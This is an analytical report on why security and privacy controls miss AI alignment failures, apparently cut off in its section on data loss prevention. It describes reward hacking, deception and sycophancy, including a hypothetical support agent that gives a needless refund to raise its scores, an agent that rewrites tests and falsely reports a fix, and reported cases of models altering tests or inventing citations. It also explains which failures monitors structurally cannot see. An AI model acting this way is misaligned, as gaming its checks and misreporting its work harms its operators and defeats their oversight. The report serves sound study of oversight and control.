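# Which AI alignment failures security and privacy controls catch, and which they miss

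## The inherited controls and the four alignment failures

AI governance means deciding which AI systems an organisation may use, on what data and under whose supervision, and checking that those systems behave acceptably. Many organisations do this by extending the safeguards they already had for information security and data protection: file access rules, software that inspects outgoing data, activity logs, and written risk assessments. A safeguard extended to AI in this way is an inherited control.

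Security and privacy staff designed these controls mainly around intruders and employees who mishandle data, but an AI system can go wrong without either. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines alignment as "ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives". An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or deployers intended, without an attacker causing it. Such failures matter more when the system is an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as files, browsers and code. An agent with a wrong objective may delete a folder, whereas a chatbot would write a bad answer.

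### Why the work lands on security and privacy teams

Probably a little over half of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance, which is a large share for a profession whose job was personal data. The widely quoted figure is 68%, which Troester-Falk, in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, attributes to a salary survey by the IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals. That figure probably comes from the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), where it has a smaller base. In the report, 80% of respondents had taken on some duty beyond privacy, and 68% of that group had taken on AI governance. This makes about 54% of all respondents, close to the report's separate finding that 55% of privacy professionals work in functions with AI governance responsibilities.

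Privacy and security teams more often share AI governance work than have primary responsibility for it. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) drew on a 2024 survey of more than 670 people. It found that primary responsibility lay with privacy in 22% of cases, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17% and security in only 5%. In the same research, privacy teams had taken on or would take on added AI governance duties in 57% of organisations, and security teams in 53%. The IAPP mostly surveys its own profession, and Ashley Casovan, who directs its AI Governance Center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance* (2026) that this introduces "a little bias".

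Security chiefs give a different picture, which depends heavily on company size. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. The CISO is primarily accountable for AI governance at 26% of companies with revenue under $1 billion, more often than any other executive. At companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, the CISO is primarily accountable at 7%, and a chief AI officer or head of AI is the most common owner. Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. Experts warned in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) that where ownership is unclear, CISOs could take the blame for incidents they cannot prevent.

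Whoever holds the title, the tools tend to come from security and privacy. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu, the security chief in China of the consumer health company Haleon, writes that AI usually arrives as a business request, such as a commercial team wanting to summarise customer feedback. Somebody then asks what data employees will put into the tool, whether it can open internal documents and who can review the logs. Those are privacy and security questions, and the organisation already has tools to answer them, including access management, data loss prevention and logging. Sentinella and colleagues describe organisations similarly adding questions about AI to the privacy assessments they already carry out. Troester-Falk adds that the teams best suited to the technical work are often overloaded or do not exist yet, so the privacy team absorbs it.

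Much of this inheritance is reasonable. Troester-Falk points out that vendor oversight, documentation and escalation were privacy work long before anyone called them AI governance. In *The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative*, Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola accept that many organisations manage AI risk by extending existing functions, but argue that this approach breaks down as adoption grows and that a dedicated team should take over. (SchianodiCola advises Credo AI, an AI governance company, so the recommendation is not disinterested.) A new team would settle who runs the controls, but if it kept the same controls, it would have the same information as the old teams.

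### The four controls and the harm each one expects

Information security has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US government standard, gives the usual definitions of confidentiality, "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", and integrity, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Availability means that people can reach and use the information, or the system that holds it, when they need to. If a payroll file leaks, confidentiality has failed. If someone secretly changes a salary in it, integrity has failed, and if the payroll server is down on pay day, availability has failed. All three are properties of information and the systems around it. Alignment is about purpose, and none of the three describes the purpose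 for which an authorised program uses the information.

**Access control** is the set of rules that decide which user or program may perform which action on which resource. Shared computers have always needed it because their users should not all be able to read and change everything. For example, it can let a payroll clerk but not a salesperson edit salaries. Good practice adds least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. Access control is designed to stop unauthorised people and programs, and it relies on authorised ones to use their permissions properly. With AI, permissions tend to widen. CNAS observes that pressure to relax restrictions grows as systems improve, because an AI analyst is more useful when it has access to more data.

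**Data loss prevention (DLP)** software inspects data leaving a system and blocks or flags what matches a rule. Liu and Kuhn write in *Data Loss Prevention* that a typical enterprise sends and receives millions of emails and moves thousands of files every day, and also holds sensitive data about customers and business partners. No staff could read all that traffic, so software looks for things such as card numbers and confidentiality labels. The expected harm is a forbidden flow of data that somebody can recognise from its content or destination.

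**Audit logs** record who did what and when. Without them, an organisation that discovers a theft in June cannot find out which account copied the files in March. Security teams also search logs during events to catch intrusions early. Logging covers harm by insiders with valid permissions, which makes it broader than access control, but it still relies on harm being an event that leaves a trace, and on an investigator being able to tell a suspicious trace from an ordinary one. AI adds much more to these logs. Gu notes that prompts, outputs and an agent's stored memory now end up in what companies treat as technical logs, and that these records can hold personal data and trade secrets.

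**A data protection impact assessment (DPIA)** is the written risk assessment that EU and UK law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. Lawmakers wanted organisations to think about harm to people before a project began, while the design was still easy to change. The team describes what it plans to do with the data, explains why that is necessary, lists the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures to address those risks. DPIAs are now routine. According to the IAPP's 2024 report, the average organisation completed 153 in 2023, and the average for those headquartered in Europe was 357. A DPIA relies on people being able to describe the risks in advance from the planned use.

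### The four failures

**Specification gaming** means meeting the stated measure of success without doing what was intended. For example, a helpdesk assistant rated by the number of tickets it closes might close tickets without solving anyone's problem. When the behaviour earns reward in training, researchers call it reward hacking. CNAS recounts an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp to the people watching.

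**Goal misgeneralization** means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. For example, a mail-sorting assistant trained in an office where every urgent message came from a manager might learn to put managers' mail at the top. If a junior technician in another office then reports that the server room is flooding, the assistant puts the message at the bottom. The standard research example, which CNAS also uses, is an agent that learned to reach a coin that was always at the far right of an obstacle course. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right edge.

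People often confuse these two failures because in both the system ends up pursuing a stand-in for what its makers wanted, but the causes differ. Closing tickets was always a poor measure of helping customers, and a manager who compared a few closed tickets with what the customers experienced would have found out. The mail assistant's training scores were accurate, since it always put the urgent messages on top, but no examination of those results could have shown which of two goals it had learned.

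**Deception** means that the system causes users or overseers to believe something false through what it says, omits or hides. For example, an assistant asked to check forty invoices checks only ten and reports that all forty are in order.

**Sycophancy** means fitting answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a shop owner tells an assistant she is sure her new price list will raise profits, and it congratulates her even though the costs she pasted in show a loss on every sale. If she had said she was worried about the list, it would have agreed with that instead. Sycophancy differs from deception in that the answer depends on the user's views, whereas the invoice report would have been false whatever the user thought. The two can overlap because flattery may also leave the user with a false belief, though often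 the user already held it.

### Ordinary error and attack

Some bad results come from unreliability rather than misalignment. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an incoming Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran. CNAS cites this as a case of unreliability. The battery had the right objective but failed to achieve it. CNAS suggests telling the two kinds of failure apart by asking what would happen if the system became more capable. A system that makes errors would improve, but one with the wrong objective might get worse because it would pursue that objective more competently. For example, a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets would find more of them. By the same reasoning, a more capable helpdesk assistant would find more ways to close a ticket.

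It can be hard to tell a mistake from a deception in a single case. A false citation in a legal memo might be either, and the text of the memo is the same both ways. CNAS reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, sometimes invented facts and citations in tests on conversations that resembled real use, and that its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers) contradicted what it told the user. To someone who has only the memo, the false citation looks like a mistake even when the chain of thought shows that it is a deception.

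An attack differs from both because it involves an adversary. The best-known attack on AI systems is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Troester-Falk assigns testing for prompt injection to the security team, which makes sense because security teams already look for adversaries. CNAS warns that a compromised model and a misaligned one may behave alike, and that many of the same detection tools apply to both. But misalignment can arise in training without any adversary, in which case an investigation that looks for an intruder will not find one. Even so, the US government now counts misaligned objectives among the security risks of AI agents.

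The inherited controls can catch an alignment failure if it takes a form they already check for. For example, an agent might email a customer list to an outside address because it confused two similar addresses (an error), because it followed an instruction hidden in an incoming message (an attack), or because it was working towards a target for fast replies and sending the whole list was the quickest way to answer a query (specification gaming). A DLP rule that recognises customer lists would stop the email in all three cases, because it matches only on the data.

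### Several failures in one event

A real incident can fit more than one of these categories. For example, CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, occasionally changed the tests in a coding task to make it look as if it had succeeded, even when its instructions told it not to. This behaviour is mild, and the more severe misalignment on record when CNAS wrote in March 2026 came from experiments, not deployed systems.

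Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a billing program and tells it that the job is done when the automated tests pass. The agent cannot find the fault, so it rewrites two of the tests to make them pass and reports that the program is fixed. Rewriting the tests is specification gaming, and the report is deception. If the engineer had mentioned that she suspected the rounding code, and the agent reported that she was right only because she had said so, the report would also be sycophantic. Goal misgeneralization may be an underlying cause, though one incident would not be enough to tell. If passing tests and working programs always went together in training, the agent may have learned to pursue passing tests instead of working programs.

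The rewritten tests are changed files, each recorded with a time and an account name. The false report is a sentence in a message, and it has the same form as a true one. The agent had permission to edit the files and to send the message. The controls can catch a failure only if it changes something they check.

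## What a control must observe to catch a failure

An AI agent might answer support tickets for an online shop, with permission to read customers' accounts, issue refunds of up to $50 and close tickets. The shop scores it on the number of tickets it closes and the satisfaction ratings customers leave afterwards. A customer writes that her $40 headphones have stopped working. The agent opens her account, sees that the headphones are under guarantee and refunds the $40. It tells her about the refund and closes the ticket, and she leaves a five-star rating.

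Now suppose the headphones work and she only asked how to pair them with her phone. Explaining might take several messages and annoy her, so the agent refunds the $40 instead, and she again leaves five stars. This is specification gaming, because both scores rise even though the shop has lost $40 and the agent hasn't answered her question. Access control, DLP and the audit log would have the same input in both cases.

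| Control | What it reads | Headphones broken | Question about pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Who does what to which resource | Agent reads account 4471, refunds $40 and closes the ticket, all within its permissions | The same |
| DLP | Content and destination of outgoing data | "Your refund of $40 is on its way", sent to the customer's own address | The same |
| Audit log | Time, user and action | 10:02 account read; 10:03 refund issued; 10:03 message sent; 10:04 ticket closed | The same |

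The DPIA cannot help here, because the team finished it before the agent handled its first ticket.

### A definition of structural invisibility

A run is everything that happens in one task from start to finish, and a control's observation is the part of the run that it reads. A failure is structurally invisible to a control if, for every run containing the failure, some acceptable run produces the same observation. The control must treat the two runs alike because its verdict depends only on its observation. Any rule that stops the refund for the pairing question also stops the refund for the broken headphones, whatever the threshold.

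Whether a failure is visible depends on the control. If the log also stored the customer's messages, its entries would differ between the two cases, but someone would still have to read them and know what a good answer looks like.

Researchers who model machines and software as sequences of events have a nearly identical concept, called opacity. *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) defines a system as opaque if every secret run has a non-secret run with the same observation, and weakly opaque if only some secret runs do. Engineers usually want opacity. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) describes it as a guarantee that an intruder can never be certain that the system is in a secret state. With an alignment failure, the failure takes the place of the secret and the control that of the intruder. The weak form is probably more common. For example, an agent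 that games its score leaves an ordinary record when it refunds $40, but an unusual one when it closes tickets without opening them.

The definition is about certainty, and most security alerts do not aim for certainty. Forty refunds in an hour could be a proper response to a faulty batch of headphones, so forty gamed refunds also have an acceptable counterpart, but they are still a good reason to look. The likelihood ratio measures how good a reason:

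likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the failure occurred ÷ probability of the observation if it did not

The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of seeing it when a failure has occurred divided by the probability of seeing it when none has. Multiplying the odds of a failure before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If an alert goes off for 20% of gamed tickets and 20% of properly handled ones, the ratio is 1, and a flagged ticket is no more likely to be gamed than one picked at random. If it goes off for 60% of gamed tickets and 20% of the others, the ratio is 3 and the alert triples the odds, though the number of false alarms still depends on how rare gaming is.

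If every possible observation is equally likely in failing and acceptable runs (a likelihood ratio of 1), processing the same data more cleverly cannot help a control tell them apart. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result, to software that approves or blocks an agent's actions. For a given amount of information and a given rate of misses, no rule or combination of rules produces fewer false blocks than a test based on the likelihood ratio. When that ratio is always 1, any rule blocks the same share of failing and acceptable runs, so catching 90% of the failures means blocking 90% of the good work, which is no better than blocking at random. Adding information can improve the best available trade-off between misses and false blocks, and cannot make it worse.

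To test whether a control can catch a failure, an evaluator lists exactly what the control observes and looks for an acceptable run that would produce the same observations. If one exists, the evaluator then estimates how much more often the failure produces those observations than acceptable work does.

### What a monitor of single runs can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines the limits of mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

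Such a monitor has access only to the current run, so its rule must be one that each run passes or fails by itself. It has no access to future steps, so it cannot allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will make up for it, and it must be able to reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing occurs at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. Schneider used these limits to prove that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and he showed that they cannot enforce all of those.

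Access control passes this test, because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. For the support agent, "no refund over $50" and "no closing a ticket before opening the account" would pass too. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" would not, because however long a customer has waited, an answer might still come. In Schneider's similar example from electronic commerce, a monitor can prevent a provider who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the provider deliver, since the provider may stop. If the shop set a three-day deadline for answers, the rule would have a definite point of failure. A monitor could then report a late answer but could not prevent one, because it cannot stop time from passing.

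Schneider also showed that some security policies depend on more than a single run. For example, whether information flows from one variable to another depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. Monitors described as preventing such flows actually enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless behaviour.

### Properties that need several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents a general theory of such policies. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. One of the paper's examples is a limit on average response time across all runs, which allows a slow run if enough others are fast. Another is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe.

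A control that observes only single runs can miss a leak. For example, one program unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit. It leaks the secret every time, yet the first program could also have produced each of its outputs.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k*-safety if a violation can always be demonstrated with at most *k* runs. They proved that checking such a requirement amounts to checking an ordinary safety property on *k* copies of the system running side by side. The observer in their theory differs from Schneider's monitor only in that she can restart the system and compare several runs.

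*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies both theories to AI agents. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but may not let the reasons for busy slots influence what it offers. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where one busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where that same busy slot is a confidential job interview. Both offered slots are free and either offer is acceptable on its own, so only a comparison of the two runs shows that the confidential reason affected the offer.

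Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that checks each run separately and never raises a false alarm can't detect violations of a rule that compares runs. Any run agrees with itself, so each run is compliant on its own, and flagging it would be a false alarm. They then had nine language models judge runs from such violations one step at a time. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked a step in 3 trials, about as often as it did on harmless runs. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine models flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. None of the six agent guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

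These papers are about authorization, and the two older ones deal with conventional software. None applies these results to specification gaming, deception, sycophancy or goal misgeneralization. The application that follows is new reasoning that their proofs do not cover.

### What each failure requires a control to know

To catch specification gaming, a control needs information about what the shop intended its scores to measure. Checking the agent against the scores alone finds nothing wrong because, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, reward hacking often optimises the objective exactly as specified. In the formal account given by *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers care about a true objective that nobody observes directly, so they train on a proxy, which is misspecified when it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective. The shop's proxy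 ranks the pairing refund above a patient explanation that earns four stars, but the shop would prefer the explanation.

The same gap exists in the instructions people give a finished agent. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a prompt "a lossy projection" of what the user has in mind, which includes options the user rejected without recording why. The shop never wrote "do not refund people who only have a question", because a human employee would not have needed to be told.

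Once someone has written down the intention, observing one run can be enough to catch a failure. A refund for working headphones is a bad event that happens at a definite point, so under Schneider's theory a monitor can stop it. But such a refund is difficult to recognise. Ray contrasts a cap on total transfers, which software can check exactly, with the question of whether an email contains personal information, which needs a judge that sometimes errs. Deciding whether a product is faulty also needs such a judge. Adding a field for the reason to the refund form would not help much if the agent fills it in.

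To catch deception, a control needs evidence of what the agent had reason to believe. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop charged her twice. The agent opens her account, replies that there was only one charge and closes the ticket. If the page showed one charge, the answer was honest. If it showed two and the agent denied it because a dispute would have kept the ticket open, the answer was deceptive. The log entries and the outgoing message would be the same in both cases. Comparing the reply with the bank's records would not show whether the agent was deceptive, because the page may have been out of date and shown one charge when there had been two. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which matches the facts, from an honest one, which matches what the agent believes.

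A saved copy of the page would separate deception from an honest mistake in most cases, though an agent that had misread the page would still appear to be lying. It is harder to establish what the agent believed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a behavioural definition, in which an agent believes something if it acts as though it were true and would act differently if it observed that it was false. Testing for belief then means changing the inputs and comparing runs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly compares a model's answer under pressure to mislead with its answer to a neutral question about the same fact. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that it is hard to tell whether a changed scenario has altered a model's beliefs or merely led it to play a role.

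*AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects rather than by intent, as signals that give the receiver false beliefs and lead to actions that benefit the system. A control based on that definition would need evidence of what the customer came to believe, which the shop's logs do not record either.

Catching sycophancy requires knowing what the agent would have told a user with a different opinion. Suppose a customer says that the extended warranty on a keyboard sounds worth buying, and the agent agrees because the warranty covers spills. An agent that is not sycophantic would say this to every customer, but a sycophantic one would have told a doubtful customer that the warranty was a waste of money. Both agents may give this customer the same reply word for word, so even a control that reads the whole conversation cannot tell them apart. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as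 a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreement alone does not count.

This problem has the same form as the one with the scheduling assistant. The substance of the agent's answer to a question must be the same whatever the user's opinion, and a single run shows the answer for only one opinion. If the agent's answers vary at random, even two runs are too few, and the tester has to compare how often each answer occurs under each opinion.

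In practice, the equation needs three qualifications. First, the opinions must not carry relevant evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to users is part of a generally useful process by which models revise answers in light of what people tell them. For example, a customer who mentions that she drinks coffee at her desk should get a different answer about spill cover. Second, the comparison must be about substance. Pandey and colleagues at first thought they had found a leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model had offered the same slots in both conditions, and the apparent signal came from a word that their software counted. Third, some sycophancy is visible in a single run. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes exaggerated praise of the user, which anyone reading the transcript can see, from agreement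 with a user's claim that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give.

Catching goal misgeneralization requires knowing how an agent will behave in conditions it has not yet met. Suppose that in training, customers stopped replying only after their problems were solved. One agent learned to close a ticket when the problem is solved, and another learned to close it when the customer stops replying. Both behave the same way until a fault in the shop's mail system starts losing customers' replies. The second agent then closes the tickets of people who are still waiting for help.

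Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous when two goals make the same behaviour optimal throughout it. They proved that a training method that accepts any agent that performs well in such an environment may produce one with the wrong goal. Good results there cannot show which goal the agent has learned, as with the mail-sorting assistant. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls two hypotheses about a system behaviourally equivalent under a test if they give every possible result the same probability. No decision rule that uses only those results can then separate them. Resetting the agent does not help if the tester keeps replaying old tickets. She needs tickets on which the two goals would lead to different actions, and she has to think of the mail fault before it happens.

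### When side effects reveal a failure

A security engineer might object that these requirements are too strict. No control observes an employee's intention to steal, but security teams still catch thieves by looking for behavior that tends to accompany theft, such as large downloads at night. On this view, a control only needs to observe a side effect that is more common with the failure than without it.

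Some of the support agent's failures would have side effects that a control can observe. These arise when a shortcut changes which steps the agent takes, how often it takes them, or what the customer does next. If the agent closes tickets without reading the account, the log will be missing the account lookups. If it gives a refund in response to every awkward question, each log entry will look ordinary, but the shop's refunds per hundred tickets will go up.

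Pandey and colleagues measured how much a guard improves when it keeps a running total of disclosures. They gave Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible on its own but the user had agreed to only a limited amount overall. Without a guard, the model exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked what the agent had already disclosed had the information needed to catch the failure, and it reduced the number to zero without blocking any harmless runs.

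Later events can also expose a failure that was invisible when it happened. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, illustrates this with small model systems whose errors an observer cannot see directly. In one system, the error always leads to a visible signal soon afterwards, so the observer can infer it. In another, the signal always comes eventually, but with no limit on the delay. In a third, nothing visible ever changes, so the observer never finds out. The support agent's failures could follow any of these patterns. A customer whose ticket the agent closed without an answer will probably write again within days. A customer wrongly told that there was no second charge may notice it on a bank statement next week or next year. The customer who got $40 back for asking about pairing has no reason to complain.

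As with the pairing refund, the people affected by sycophancy are often pleased, so satisfaction ratings could mislead a monitor. If gamed tickets earn five stars more often than properly handled ones, a low rating is evidence against gaming (a likelihood ratio below 1), and a reviewer who checks the worst-rated tickets will see mostly honest work.

Useful side effects can also disappear once a control acts on them. Ray shows that when blocking an action changes what an agent tries next, error rates measured without the block may not hold with it in place. If the shop notices the gap in the log and forbids closing a ticket before opening the account, an agent maximising the same scores may open every account and still close tickets without an answer. The log would look normal, and the shop would need to measure the likelihood ratio again with the rule in force.

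## Access control and data loss prevention

Access control and data loss prevention (DLP) both allowed the support agent to refund $40 to the customer who only wanted help pairing her headphones. Whether stricter rules could have stopped the refund depends on how the two controls make decisions and which facts the shop can give them.

### How access control decides

When the agent requests the refund, the refund system first identifies the agent from its token, a short piece of data showing which permissions the shop's login service has granted it. The system then reads the requested action (a refund of $40) and the resource (account 4471), and may also check the context, such as the time of day or whether the account has an open ticket. It then compares these facts with the shop's rules. One rule lets support agents refund up to $50 on an account with an open ticket, so the system allows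 the refund. If no rule covered the request, a well-configured system would deny it.

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each role a fixed set of permissions and assigns users to roles. For example, everyone in the shop's "support" role can issue refunds. Attribute-based access control uses facts about the user, the resource and the situation to decide whether to allow a request, so the shop can require an open ticket, or an order less than two years old. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers both approaches under AC-3, access enforcement. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, applies to programs that act on a user's behalf, so an organisation can use it for agents without waiting for a new standard.

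Adding an attribute can expose a bad refund if the attribute's value comes from somewhere other than the agent. For example, the shop could allow refunds only after the warehouse has scanned the returned headphones. That would stop the pairing refund, though customers with broken headphones would have to wait for their money. But the scan shows only that the headphones came back, so an agent pursuing closed tickets and five-star ratings could tell the customer to return a working pair, and the rule would allow the refund. Access control checks whether an action is permitted, so it can allow actions that do nothing for the task.

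### Least privilege for agents

An administrator can work out what access a payroll clerk needs by listing the clerk's duties, but an agent's needs are harder to predict because it chooses its steps as it goes. If a customer asks why her parcel is late, the agent may need the order record, the courier's website, the warehouse's stock list or the customer's earlier emails, depending on what it finds. Some tasks will fail if the administrator grants only the order record, but granting all four will leave some of that access unused in most tasks.

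NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the same question among the open problems of data minimisation, along with the more basic problem of working out what data a request in ordinary language requires.

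Organisations often resolve the uncertainty by granting too much access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owners granted the access to reduce friction and reviewed it only once, at deployment. A smaller example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only its user's.

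Many agents do not have their own permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes people giving agents their passwords or running them under their own accounts. An agent on Alice's account can do everything Alice can do, and no rule can restrict the agent without also restricting Alice. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. It also favours short-lived credentials over permanent keys, which work for anyone who obtains them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

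A separate identity makes it possible to limit an agent's permissions to one task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project on connecting AI agents, notes that the usual process for granting tokens doesn't tie them to a task's objective or duration. Newer specifications allow finer grants, so the shop could issue a token that permits one refund of up to $50 on account 4471 until the ticket closes. An agent with that token could not access another customer's account, whatever goal it was pursuing.

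It could still make the pairing refund. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) points out that a valid token does not prove that a tool call matches what a person delegated. Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions online without breaking out of their test environment. He proposes narrowing authority each time one program hands work to another, and giving every action a verifiable record of who authorised it. This would catch an agent that used a permission meant for a different task. But the record for the pairing refund would be valid, because the shop did authorise the agent to resolve that ticket and issue refunds.

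Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Access control could then compare that intent with the purpose of the task. But the agent would write the statement of intent itself, as it would a reason field on the refund form, so the statement could be false. Even an honest statement may not help much, since the guard that checked declared purposes in Pandey and colleagues' calendar experiment made little difference.

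### Human approval

The usual advice is to require human approval for actions that could do serious harm. ASD and its partners recommend it "where the cost of error is high", such as when deleting critical records, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In July, ASD (2026) again recommended approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. The idea is older than AI agents, and Special Publication 800-53 includes dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve certain actions.

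Unlike an access rule, a person can judge whether an action makes sense, but only if she has the relevant facts. Suppose a supervisor's screen shows "Refund $40, account 4471, product faulty". She has the same facts as the refund system, plus a reason that the agent wrote. To catch the gaming, she would have to open the conversation and find that the customer had asked about pairing. Approval is also weak against sycophancy, because the approver is often the person whose opinion the agent has echoed.

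Asking for approval more often does not solve this. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which an agent asks so often that users click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending people login prompts until they accept one. NIST mentions one alternative, a "flight plan" that the user approves before the agent starts. This reduces interruptions, but a plan to "refund the customer if the product is faulty" still leaves the agent to decide whether the product is faulty. Approval therefore suits rare, large and irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer database, but does little about a long series of $40 refunds.

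### The agent as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that the US government treat AI models in sensitive work as potential insider risks, like people who might misuse their authorised access. The memorandum comes mainly from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It reduces insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether intentional or not. Since official definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", an agency can apply them to a model without deciding whether it has intentions.

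Agencies could apply much of what they do about human insiders to AI models. They assess people before granting access, keep vetting them afterwards, monitor activity on classified networks and step in when someone seems to be heading towards a harmful act. For models, Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests in conditions that resemble the planned use, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and further controls to contain a model that gets past both. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access.

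The legal definitions apply less well to AI models. Most of the rules that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency could comply fully without ever examining the model that reads its classified files.

The memorandum overstates the similarity between the risks from models and people when it calls them "functionally indistinguishable". Security vetting looks at matters such as debts, foreign contacts and criminal records, and a model has none of these. The threat of prison does not deter it either. Every copy of a model may also share the same flaw, while an employee's flaw usually doesn't spread to colleagues. Models are easier to test, though, because an examiner can put one through the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, which nobody can do with a job applicant.

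The comparison also fits some alignment failures better than others. Pistillo and colleagues focus on leaks, sabotage, theft, and lying to conceal them. Insider programmes do not usually look for analysts who tell their superiors what they want to hear, though such analysts can do great harm, and a version for AI would probably overlook sycophantic models too. Pistillo and colleagues draw mostly on experiments, and they acknowledge that models that misbehave in adversarial tests will not necessarily do so in deployment.

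US agencies have since adopted a definition that does not depend on a person. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what most people call advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, including implicit ones. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions do not count. The guidance distinguishes this from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target of the harm instead of its source. An unauthorised payment can therefore be a control incident even if nobody has broken into a system. A single $40 refund is hardly significant, but thousands of them might qualify, because the shop had an implicit policy against paying people who only have a question.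 The guidance is voluntary, and someone would still have to notice the refunds.

### How DLP decides

Data loss prevention (DLP) software covers channels such as email, web uploads, chat and USB drives, as well as requests to outside tools when agents are in use. It extracts the text from a message and its attachments and checks it against several kinds of rule.

Some data loss prevention rules look for a pattern, such as a payment card number. Most payment cards have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Only about one in ten random 16-digit strings passes that check, so the software can ignore most order numbers and tracking codes. Other rules use fingerprints, which are short codes that the software computes from passages of a protected document and stores. If an outgoing message produces the same codes, it probably contains those passages. Others look for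 sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", that a person or program has attached to a file.

After a match, the rule's action also depends on the sender, the destination and the amount of data. The shop might let a customer's address pass in an email to that customer, flag a message with 20 addresses for review and block one with 500. Special Publication 800-53 covers such decisions under AC-4, information flow enforcement, and has a separate provision on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data.

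DLP can stop an agent from disclosing marked records, whatever the reason, as when an agent tries to email a customer list to an outside address. It relies on patterns, fingerprints and labels, so it misses a sensitive file that has no label or fingerprint and fits no pattern. It can also miss data that has been reworded.

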